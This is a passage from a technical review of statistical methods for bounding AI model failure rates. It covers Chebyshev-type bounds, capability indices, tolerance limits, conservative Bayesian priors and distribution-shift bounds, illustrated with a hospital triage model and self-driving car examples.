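| What testers know about the errors | Chance of exceeding the average by 3 standard deviations | By 6 standard deviations | Margin for 1 in 10,000, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00135 | about 1 in a billion | 3.7 |
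| Single-peaked and symmetric | 0.025 | 0.006 | 47 |
| Single-peaked | 0.044 | 0.012 | 67 |
| Average and spread only | 0.10 | 0.027 | 100 |

Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 standard deviations divides the figure for normal errors by more than a million, but divides the other figures by four at most. Assuming that the errors have a single peak, or that they are symmetric, lowers the bound by a roughly constant factor, but the bound still falls only with the inverse square of the margin. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) lists a further condition on the curvature of the tail, which reduces the single-peaked bound at 3 standard deviations only from 0.044 to 0.040.

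The normal row is unsuitable for the waiting-time model because the model's errors can't be negative, whereas a normal distribution with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 9.5 would be negative 38% of the time. An engineer who looked up 6 standard deviations in a normal table would report a failure rate of 1 in a billion for a system that might fail on 1 patient in 37.

The worst-case bounds are more useful when the required failure rate is lenient. A rate of 1 in 20 requires a margin of 4.4 standard deviations if the error distribution can have any shape, or 2.8 if it has a single peak. Blatman and colleagues recommend such bounds for contaminated material from nuclear sites, where there may be only about ten measurements and no good reason to assume a normal distribution.

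### Capability indices and six sigma

Factories often summarise the margin in a process capability index. The most common one, Cpk, is the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. An index of 1 means a margin of 3 standard deviations. An index of 2 means a margin of 6, which is the target that the "six sigma" quality programme is named after.

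The Six Sigma programme is known for its promise of 3.4 defects per million. This rate is calculated from a normal distribution, after allowing the process average to drift 1.5 standard deviations towards a limit, which leaves a margin of 4.5 standard deviations. With the same margin, a single-peaked process could produce up to about 21,000 defects per million, and a process of unknown shape up to about 47,000. Ion and colleagues say that the risk of products falling outside their specification was their main reason for studying the bounds.

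A more modest factory rule doesn't depend on the normal distribution. According to Blatman and colleagues, the traditional three-sigma rule is that 95% of products lie within 3 standard deviations of the average. This holds for any process whose distribution has a single peak, since at most 4.9% of its products can lie outside that range. Without a single peak, up to 11% could.

The index is a ratio of measured quantities, and the normal assumption is needed only when someone converts it to a defect rate. The assumption is often reasonable near the average, where many small, independent causes add up, but extreme errors can have causes of their own, such as a broken tool or, for a model, a kind of patient missing from the training data. The assumption is hard to check from a sample, because most of the data lie near the average and the defect rate depends on the tail. If a process is normal,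 a thousand products will include only one or two that exceed the average by more than 3 standard deviations, and almost certainly none that exceed it by 6.

### A capability index for AI products

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, have adapted the capability index to AI. The developer and the customer agree on a minimum success rate, and the developer tests the product on a sample that matches the mix of cases in use. The developer then draws 1,000 new samples from the test results, with replacement, to obtain a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. This technique is called bootstrapping. The index is

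(average − required minimum) / (average − lower end of the interval).

Albertini and colleagues treat an index below 1 as unacceptable and one above 2 as excellent. They tried the method on two systems already in commercial use. One estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs and had to be right on 70% of images. It was right on 35 of 42, which gave an interval from 71.4% to 92.9% and an index of 1.12. The other detects credit card fraud and had to catch 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, which gave an index of 1.98.

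The bootstrap avoids the normal assumption, but it also changes what the index measures. A factory divides by the spread of individual products, while this index divides by the uncertainty about an average, which shrinks as testing continues. More testing can therefore raise a model's index without improving the model. The published interval for the fraud detector is nearly three times as wide as one would expect from 9,033 frauds, and with the expected interval the same detector would have an index of about 5.6. A model can also pass while failing often, as the deck-space model did despite being wrong on one image in six.

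With only 42 images, the result also depends on how the developer calculates the interval. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, described in the previous section, starts at about 68.6%, which would lower the index to 0.9 and change the verdict to unacceptable. A model that was right on exactly 70% of images would have a 3.8% chance of getting at least 35 of the 42 right. That is low enough to rule out 70% accuracy with a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, but not with the two-sided interval. The evidence that the index helps is also thin. It comes from interviews with four practitioners who liked the method, two of whom were responsible for the systems. The study did not test whether the index predicts later performance.

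### Assuming that a classifier's scores are normal

Many classifiers calculate a score for each case and compare it with a cutoff, so they fail when a score falls on the wrong side. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses this to bound the failure rate. For example, if the scores of malignant tumours are normally distributed, the chance that one falls below the cutoff depends only on how many standard deviations the cutoff is from their average.

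Günther and Liggesmeyer estimate the average and the standard deviation from test cases and replace both with pessimistic limits. They then add the chance that one of these limits is wrong, and choose the confidence levels that minimize the total. When they simulated scores that really were normally distributed, the resulting bound was too low in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials.

They applied the method to a simple breast cancer classifier, using half of a public set of 683 cases for training and half for testing. The error counts in the table follow from the rates they published.

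| | Malignant cases | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 10 of 222 (4.5%) |
| Failure rate estimated from normal scores | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Upper bound | 6.4% | 7.5% |

The benign scores failed a statistical test for normality, and the estimate that assumed normality was well below the observed rate. Günther and Liggesmeyer conclude that the method breaks down here, but they do not say how close to normal the scores have to be. The malignant scores passed the test, but 120 scores are too few to show much about the tail. The 1.6% estimate corresponds to a margin of 2.15 standard deviations. At that margin, a score could fail up to 7.9% of the time if its distribution has a single peak, and up to 18% if the shape is unknown. Both figures exceed the 6.4% upper bound, even before allowing for error in the estimated average and spread.

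The normal assumption brought little benefit. Counting one error in 120 cases gives an upper bound of 3.9% at 95% confidence. Günther and Liggesmeyer's figure also includes the chance that its confidence limit is wrong. Including that chance raises the count-based bound to about 6.4%, the same as theirs, without any assumption about shape.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed is more useful when they lie so far from the cutoff that a test of practical size finds no failures, but testers then have no failures to check the assumption against. With normal scores, an average 3.7 standard deviations from the cutoff would meet a required failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the scores were known only to have a single peak, the failure rate at that distance could be 300 in 10,000.

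Ion and colleagues give a similar example for a common measure of classifier quality, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For one pair of normal score distributions, this probability is 0.9997. If the scores are known only to be single-peaked, with a slightly stronger condition on one of the two groups, the probability is guaranteed only to be at least 0.966. The classifier could then rank up to 3.4% of pairs wrongly, instead of 0.03%.

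### When the average and spread are themselves estimates

Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities take the average and spread as known. Testers have to estimate both from a sample, which may not contain the rare large errors. In the worst case for the waiting-time model, one patient in 37 has a 60-minute error. About a quarter of random samples of 50 patients would include no such patient. In those samples every error would be 1.4 minutes, so the estimated spread would be zero and Cantelli's formula would give a failure rate of zero.

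Blatman and colleagues warn that plugging in estimates can make the bounds too optimistic. To correct for this, they bootstrap the sample, calculate the bound for each resample and report a high value, such as the 95th percentile. This allows for ordinary sampling variation, but resampling can't reveal errors that the original sample missed.

Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, describe a bound from 1984 that works directly with estimates. It applies to deviations in either direction, for which the bound with a known average and spread is Chebyshev's 1/v². After N sampled cases, the chance that the next one lies at least λ estimated standard deviations from the estimated average is at most

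⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²) / (N²λ²)⌋ / (N + 1),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. With 50 cases and a margin of 6 standard deviations, the bound is 3.9%, compared with 2.8% if the average and spread were known.

The rounded number is never less than 1, so the bound can't fall below 1/(N + 1), however wide the margin. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 10,000 cases and, even with that many, a margin of about 100 standard deviations. The probability is an average over all the samples that testers might have drawn. They would need more cases to have 95% confidence that the bound holds for the system they actually tested.

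### Tolerance limits for any distribution

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that uses neither the average nor the spread. Testers run the system n times and take the largest error as a tolerance limit, a value that a stated share of future errors will not exceed. The largest error covers less than 95% of future errors only if all n errors come from the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95^n. That probability drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 runs give 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

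The calculation works for any continuous distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that only limits based on the ranking of the observations work this generally. Blatman and colleagues report that Germany's nuclear safety institute brought the method into reactor safety in the early 1990s. Engineers repeatedly run a computer simulation of the plant with randomly varied inputs and compare the largest result with a safety limit.

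The 59 runs support only a claim about 95% of cases. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the method because repeating it can easily produce a higher limit. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of containing a larger maximum than the first. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports an experiment with 1,000 sets of 59 runs, in which about 940 of the maximums covered at least 95% of the distribution, close to the 952 that theory predicts. The method therefore achieved its stated confidence, but up to 5% of results can still exceed a valid limit, by any amount.

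The hospital needs 99.99% coverage for the waiting-time model, which takes 29,956 runs if the largest error is used as the limit. This equals the number of clean tests in the previous section, because the largest error is below 60 minutes only if every test passes. Using the second-largest error takes 93 runs for 95% coverage and about 47,400 for 99.99%, the same as the plan that allows one failure. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that these limits are often stricter than necessary, because each must be one of the observed errors. With 80 runs and 95% coverage, for example, testers still have to use the largest error, which gives 98.3% confidence when they asked for 95%.

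Recording the size of each error helps when a model fails its test. If the largest of 29,956 errors were 75 minutes, a pass/fail test would show only that the model had failed at least once. With the tolerance limit, the hospital could subtract 16 minutes from every estimated wait and certify the adjusted model at 95% confidence, without new tests.

Split conformal prediction, a popular way to attach error margins to learned models, works on the same principle. The developer sets some cases aside, ranks the model's errors on them and uses one of the largest as the margin for future predictions. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this method to Wilks's limits, which clarifies that the advertised coverage is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 59 cases set aside and the largest error as the margin, that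 average is 98.3%, but for the sample actually drawn, the developer can be 95% confident only that coverage is at least 95%.

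## How far can partial prior knowledge reduce the testing?

The triage model needs 30,000 clean tests regardless of how carefully its developers built it. But a hospital usually knows something about a model before testing starts, such as how the vendor checked it or how similar products performed. Bayesian inference lets an assessor use this evidence. The assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then reweights each rate by how probable the test results would be if that rate were the true one. In this section, "confidence" means the updated probability that the failure rate is at or below the required rate.

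### Why a full prior is hard to defend

A full prior gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Assessors therefore tend to pick a standard formula that looks plausible. Zhao and colleagues object that such a formula adds assumptions the assessor can't justify. The assumptions do little harm if the data outweigh them, but after a test run with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on them.

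Three priors from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much the conclusion depends on the prior's exact formula. All three are beta distributions with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but they give probabilities of 60%, 63% and 83% that the rate is no higher than this average. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probabilities rise to about 80%, 86% and 98%. An assessor who knew only the average would have no reason to choose one of these priors over the others.

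Although a uniform prior gives equal weight to every rate between 0 and 1, it implies only a 1 in 10,000 chance, before testing, that the triage model meets the required rate. With this prior, 95% confidence takes 29,955 clean tests, only one fewer than the standard calculation.

### Stating only part of the prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the probabilities of a few ranges of failure rates, rather than a full prior. Many priors match these statements, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

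Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the triage model's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and has no further opinion. The chance of passing n tests, (1 − x)^n, falls as the failure rate x rises, so confidence is lowest under the following conditions:

- The 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate the belief allows, where clean tests support it least.
- The other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000. There the model breaks the requirement but has the best possible chance of passing the tests anyway.
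- Nothing lies between the two, because any probability there would count in the model's favour.

After n clean tests, the worst-case confidence in the required rate is

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n].

For 10,000 tests, the first term is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, so the confidence is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7%. About 8,300 tests are enough for 95% confidence.

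How much testing prior knowledge saves depends on how strong the belief is and how far the believed failure rate is below the required one. The table shows how many tests without a failure are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence | That the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | At most 1 in 20,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 14,900 | no number is enough |
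| 50% | 32,700 | 58,900 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 57,100 | 102,800 | no number is enough |

An assessor who is less than about 56% sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure needs more tests than the standard 30,000. This can happen because the standard calculation leaves out how likely the model was to be unacceptable before testing.

### A belief about the required rate is not enough

The last column of the table is easy to misread, because clean tests don't always raise an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model meets the required rate of 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate very slightly above it. A clean run is essentially as likely under one rate as under the other, so confidence stays at 90% after any number of tests.

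Worst-case confidence is even lower for claims stricter than the belief. If the same assessor wanted to claim a rate of 1 in 20,000, it would be zero, because all of the 90% probability could lie above that rate. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method, since the assessor has given no reason to trust the stricter claim. To benefit from testing, the assessor needs evidence that the model is probably much better than required.

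### The general result

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general problem. Their claim concerns the future: the chance that the next m uses all succeed, after a test with k successes and r failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives interval i the probability p_i. Whatever the prior looks like inside an interval, a single rate x_i can stand in for it. The worst case is then the smallest value of

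Σ x_i^r (1 − x_i)^(k + m) p_i / Σ x_i^r (1 − x_i)^k p_i,

with one x_i from each interval. The denominator is the probability of the test results, and the numerator is the probability of those results followed by m successes.

The worst prior turns out to be discrete. Each interval's probability sits either at an end of the interval or at one special rate y, which comes from solving an equation. After a test with no failures, y satisfies

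worst-case chance of m successes = (1 − y)^m × (k + m)/k.

In each interval below or above y, the probability sits at the end closest to y, because a model with a much lower failure rate would seldom fail in the next m uses, and one with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test.

The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the model passes 10,000 tests and then faces 10,000 patients. The worst-case chance that it handles all of them without a failure is 88%. The prior that gives this figure puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a failure rate of 0.82 in 10,000, which is within the required rate. Using the same prior to calculate confidence in the required rate would therefore give 100%, when the worst-case figure is 95.7%. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, which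 always makes the result too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad also measure the effect of details in a full prior that the assessor may not have intended. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and use the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. The same claim and two similar ones then require between about 39,000 and 52,000 tests, so roughly nine-tenths of the apparent evidence came from the shape of the uniform prior.

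### Self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the two-part belief to the human death rate from which Kalra and Paddock derived their 275 million miles. In their example, a developer aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% sure that the developer has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million miles.

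A death changes the worst prior. Deaths are least likely in a nearly perfect car, so the 90% moves to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. If that rate is zero, a single death permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a lower limit of one death in 10^15 miles, arguing that even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure. With this limit, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The standard calculation would require 435 million miles after one death.

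Another example is a fleet with 43 deaths whose developer claims it is 20% safer than human drivers. To support that claim, the standard method needs about 5 billion miles and a uniform prior needs 6.4 billion, but the worst-case method needs 79 billion. Much of the difference comes from the lower limit on the death rate. A limit of one death in 10^13 miles would reduce the worst-case requirement to 56 billion miles, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which limit is right.

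The triage model shows the same pattern. Suppose the assessor is also certain that the failure rate is at least 1 in a million. One failure then raises the number of tests required from 8,300 to about 54,000, compared with 47,400 for the standard plan that allows one failure. The prior belief greatly reduces the testing needed to accept a model that never fails in testing, but slightly increases it for a model that fails once.

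An assessor can also use prior knowledge to count evidence from an old version of a system towards a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs at least 170 million, far more than the 69 million that would be enough if the assessor instead had a 90% prior belief about the new version itself.

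A longer record for the old version doesn't always help. Beyond a certain point, it suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, so the possibility that the new one is worse becomes more important. For a vendor that releases a new triage model every month, evidence that each release is no worse than the last therefore matters as much as the length of the record.

### What if the tests are not independent?

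All these results assume that one test result tells us nothing about the next, apart from what it reveals about the failure rate. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a simple model that has two unknowns. One is the failure rate x, and the other is the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ equals 1, every test repeats the first result and it reduces to 1 − x. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of tests.

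If an assessor admits a small chance that tests are positively correlated but doesn't say how strongly, the worst prior includes a correlation this strong, even though nobody expects one. The table shows the resulting worst-case confidence in the required rate for the triage model and the assessor who is 90% sure of 1 in 100,000.

| Clean tests | Certain that tests are independent | 1% chance of positive correlation | 5% chance |
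|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

With a 5% chance of correlation, the confidence never reaches 95%. In the last two columns, it rises and then falls towards zero. Even a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, so a run that long without a failure makes it more plausible that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao suggest that the cases may have been unusually easy, or that the grader may be missing failures. Both could easily happen with 30,000 hospital records.

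Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In an example from Salako and Zhao, software passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants an upper bound at 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, it rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. A claim at 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt in total. Passing more tests reduces the other doubts but not the doubt about independence, and once that doubt reaches 1%, no low bound is possible.

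Correlation between test results does less damage in two cases. If the assessor is 90% sure that the software has no faults and sees a 1% chance of correlation, confidence rises until it levels off at about 98.9%. Salako and Zhao find this belief in fault-free software plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for the learned software in a car. An isolated failure can also help, because it rules out the possibility that every result repeats the first. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes many more tests.

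These are worst cases within a simple model that links each test only to the one before it and keeps that link constant. The model can't represent, for example, a winter in which many patients have the same unusual illness. The practical lesson is to look for shared causes in the test data and check the grader before collecting another 100,000 cases.

### When only the average failure rate is known

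Sometimes an assessor can state an average failure rate but not the probability of any range. The average might come from similar systems, some much better than others. It is tempting to treat this average as the true rate, and for one important purpose that is a safe thing to do. If the average is q, the probability of getting through t uses without a failure satisfies

(1 − q)^t ≤ probability of no failure ≤ 1 − q,

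as Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove. The lower bound is what we get by treating the average as certain. It holds because (1 − x)^t, plotted against x, is a curve that bends upwards. On such a curve, the average of the heights at several points is never below the height at the average point (Jensen's inequality).

Suppose the triage model's average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and it is about to assess 10,000 patients. If the rate is certainly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failures is 37%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero, the average is the same but the chance of no failures is about 90%. The chance of no failures is highest, at 99.99%, if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model always fails and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it never does.

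So for a given average failure rate, more uncertainty about the rate means a better chance of avoiding failure altogether. Ranking systems by their averages can also be badly misleading. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose failure rate is almost certainly 1 in 10,000 with one whose average rate is 1 in 100 but which is probably perfect. The first has a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 uses without failing, and the second can have a chance of nearly 99%.

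This result suits systems that a single catastrophic failure would take out of service. It is less relevant to a hospital that expects occasional failures and cares how many there are. The expected number of failures is t × q however uncertain the rate is, which is one failure in 10,000 patients in both versions of the triage example. The uncertain version has a 10% chance of about ten failures, so its harm is more concentrated.

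Testing separates the two versions further. If the model passes 5,000 tests, the chance that its rate is 1 in 1,000 falls from 10% to under 0.1%. But an assessor who knows only the average can't claim this improvement, because the worst prior with that average puts all its probability on a rate of 1 in 10,000, and passing tests doesn't change that. As with a belief about the required rate alone, the assessor also has to specify how likely the model is to be much better.

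### Where would the belief come from?

The main objection is that learned models rarely come with evidence for a strong prior belief. For conventional software, this evidence can include a proof that the program meets its specification, which a learned model lacks, or the track record of similar programs built the same way.

A track record for learned models would take a lot of testing to build. To show at 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable models have failure rates of 1 in 100,000 or less, an assessor would need 29 such models in a row to meet that goal. Checking each one would take about 300,000 test cases without a failure, ten times the number of tests that the belief is supposed to reduce. The assessor would still have to argue that the new model resembles the other 29.

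Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief can rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods, without understanding the learned part. But Zhao and colleagues also say that further research is needed on how to support beliefs strong enough for self-driving cars.

The reply works less well for triage. A fixed rule could send every patient with dangerously low blood pressure to urgent care, and engineers could check that the rule always fires. But the rule doesn't help the patients who need urgent care and have normal blood pressure. To be 90% sure that the combined system misses at most 1 patient in 100,000, the assessor would need to know how many such patients there are and how often the model misses them, which is largely what the tests were meant to measure.

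Even sound evidence doesn't produce a precise probability. Salako and Muhammad note that the best way to turn varied evidence into partial beliefs remains an open question, and suggest letting assessors give ranges instead of single figures. If the triage assessor could say only that the prior confidence was between 70% and 90%, the worst case would be 70%, and the number of clean tests required would rise from 8,300 to about 23,300.

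## What happens to a bound when the cases in use differ from the cases tested?

The bounds so far assume that testers draw their cases from the operational profile. The triage model's 30,000 test cases come from three hospitals, and a fourth hospital will have different patients. If the fourth hospital can bound how much its patients differ from those tested, it can still bound the failure rate.

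### Changes in the cases and changes in the right answer

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a hospital in a retirement town sees more patients over 80, but the right answer for a given record is the same there as elsewhere. The model's failure rate on each type of record therefore stays the same, and testers who know those rates can reweight them to match the new mix.

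Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. Suppose a new infection begins with a mild fever and becomes dangerous within hours. The incoming records may look exactly as they did before, but some that would once have described patients who could safely wait now describe patients who need urgent care. If 3 in 10,000 patients have the infection and the model labels them all as safe to wait, its failure rate rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000.

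A case consists of a record and the patient's true condition, so both kinds of shift change the operational profile. A worst-case bound can therefore cover both. Covariate shift is much easier to notice, because the hospital sees every record immediately but may learn a patient's true condition late or never.

### The worst case within a stated distance

The method is to assume that the operational profile, the distribution of cases in use, lies within a stated distance of the test distribution, and to find the highest failure rate that any such profile allows. The calculation needs only two groups of cases, those the model fails and those it passes. For a given distance, the failure rate rises most when all failing cases become more common by one factor and all passing cases become less common by another. Uneven changes within a group would increase the distance without adding failures.

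Let e be the failure rate on the test distribution and r the failure rate in use. The bound depends on how we measure distance:

- If no case becomes more than B times as common, r ≤ B × e.
- Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any group of cases. If it is at most d, r ≤ e + d.
- Chi-square distance is the squared relative change in how common each case is, averaged over the test distribution. For the two groups it equals (r − e)²/(e(1 − e)), so if it is at most c, r ≤ e + √(c × e(1 − e)).
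- Hellinger distance is the square root of ½ Σ (√q(x) − √p(x))², where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of case x in testing and in use. If it is at most h, r ≤ e + 2(1 − h²)√(h²(2 − h²)) × √(e(1 − e)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2e).

The Hellinger formula comes from *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022). For a tested failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a distance of 0.1, its three terms are 0.0001, 0.0028 and 0.0199, which add up to about 2.3%. The formula uses no information about the model except its tested failure rate, so it works for a neural network of any size.

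| Limit on the change | Tested rate 10% | Tested rate 1% | Tested rate 1 in 10,000 | Tested rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No case more than 5 times as common | 50% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Chi-square distance 0.1 | 19% | 4.1% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| Total variation distance 0.01 | 11% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hellinger distance 0.1 | 20% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The four limits are not equally strict, so the table can't show which measure is best, but it does show how each bound changes as the tested rate falls. In practice, the hospital has only an upper confidence bound on the tested rate. Putting that bound into the formula gives an upper bound on the rate in use at the same confidence, so after 30,000 tests without a failure, the column for 1 in 10,000 applies. The lower bound in that column is zero for all four limits, because the patients on whom the model fails might never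 appear in use.

### Why low failure rates are the most fragile

If the cases in use differ from the cases tested by a total variation distance of 0.01, a model's failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. The worst change replaces 1% of patients with patients on whom the model always fails. A tested failure rate of 10% could therefore rise to 11%, which is 1.1 times the tested rate, while a tested rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise to 1.01%, which is 101 times the tested rate. Even a model that never failed in testing would have an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate.

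In one experiment, Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 green and from 5 to 9 red, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier learned the colours, so it was perfect on the original digits and failed when the colours were swapped. A mixture in which 2% of digits have swapped colours lies at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 from the original. If the classifier gets all of those wrong, its failure rate is 2%, the highest possible at that distance.

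The chi-square and ratio bounds keep falling as the tested rate falls because they exclude new kinds of case. If a kind of patient with zero probability in testing appeared in use, it would be infinitely more common than in testing, and both measures of change would be infinite. The low figures in the first two rows therefore depend on the hospital never seeing a kind of patient that the test distribution lacks.

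Even a very small group of new cases can push the triage model over its required failure rate. If one patient in 1,000 is of a new kind that the model always misses, those misses add 10 failures per 10,000 patients, which is ten times the required rate. An emergency department with 200 patients a day would see such a patient only about once every five days.

Suppose the vendor builds in a margin by running 60,000 tests without a failure, which bounds the failure rate on the tested cases at 0.5 in 10,000. For the bound in use to meet the required 1 in 10,000, the total variation distance can be no more than 0.00005, or one patient in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing that a new kind of patient is that rare would need 60,000 records from the new hospital, none of them for a patient of that kind. That is as many cases as the original test, but staff would only have to recognise the new kind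 of patient, not establish each patient's true condition.

### Where could the distance come from?

One source is a known difference, such as age. In the earlier example, 10% of patients at the city hospital and 30% at the retirement-town hospital were over 80, and the model's failure rates were 0.95 and 1.85 in 10,000. Suppose testers know the city hospital's failure rate and both hospitals' age mixes, and know that only age differs, but don't know how the failure rate varies with age. The table shows what they could conclude about the retirement-town hospital from each measure of distance.

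| Measure | Distance between the hospitals | Bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 3 | 2.85 |
| Chi-square | 0.44 | 66 |
| Hellinger | 0.18 | 700 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 2,000 |

All four bounds are correct, but the last three are too loose to be useful. Weber and colleagues explain that a bound based on a distance has to cover every change of that size, including changes far worse than the one that occurred. When they randomly generated 100,000 changes in how common each class was, the failure rates always stayed within the bounds, but with a clear gap. Testers who know the failure rate in each age group can calculate 1.85 directly. Knowing what changed and how the model performs on it is therefore much more useful than knowing the size of the change.

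Testers could also draw on experience with other hospitals, by measuring how far each one lies from the national average and assuming that the next is no further than the furthest of them. If they know three hospitals, and the next is as likely as any of them to be the furthest, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the assumption is wrong. They would need to know 19 hospitals to be 95% confident in it.

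Measuring the distance is also hard. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data remains largely an open problem for realistic inputs. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use a distance based on the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. They find that the usual estimate is far too high when records have many features, even if the two distributions are identical. With d features, this error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cases, so halving it with 20 features would take about a million times as many cases. Chen and Xia reduce the error by splitting each sample in two, measuring the distance between halves from the same source, and subtracting that from the estimate.

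More data from the test distribution doesn't help with kinds of case that the distribution lacks. If none of the three test hospitals treats children, 300,000 tests there provide no more information about children than 30,000 do. This is because, as Chen and Xia point out, the probability of each right answer, given an input that never occurs in testing, can take any value without contradicting the test distribution. Older bounds that average over these probabilities are therefore undefined for such cases. The hospital using the model has to collect cases of the new kind or keep them away from it. Burton lists suppressing the model's output on unfamiliar inputs as a common safeguard, but it helps only if the system can recognise them.

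### What unlabelled cases add

A hospital can usually collect records from its own patients long before it knows which of them needed urgent care. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use such records as follows:

1. Train a second classifier to agree with the model on the tested cases and disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones.
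2. Subtract the rate of disagreement on the tested cases from the rate on the new ones. This is the disagreement discrepancy.
3. Add the discrepancy to the model's tested failure rate, plus a margin for sampling error.

The result bounds the failure rate on the new cases if the right answers don't produce a larger discrepancy than the second classifier does. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because nobody chooses the right answers to make the model fail, whereas they train the second classifier for that purpose. They concede that some assumption is unavoidable and that theirs is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error.

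The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The most cautious version of the bound held for every shift, meaning it was at least as high as the true failure rate. Four earlier methods, which aim for an accurate estimate instead of a bound, gave a figure that high for only 12% to 30% of shifts. However, the cautious bound differed from the true rate by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods. A less cautious version was 15 points off and held for 99% of shifts. It held for only 75% when developers had trained the model to make old and new cases look alike, because this training also makes it harder for the second classifier to disagree with the model only on the new cases.

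The method is too coarse for the triage model. With 30,000 tested cases and 30,000 new records, the margin for sampling error at 95% confidence is

√((30,000 + 4 × 30,000) × ln 20 / (2 × 30,000 × 30,000)) = 1.6%,

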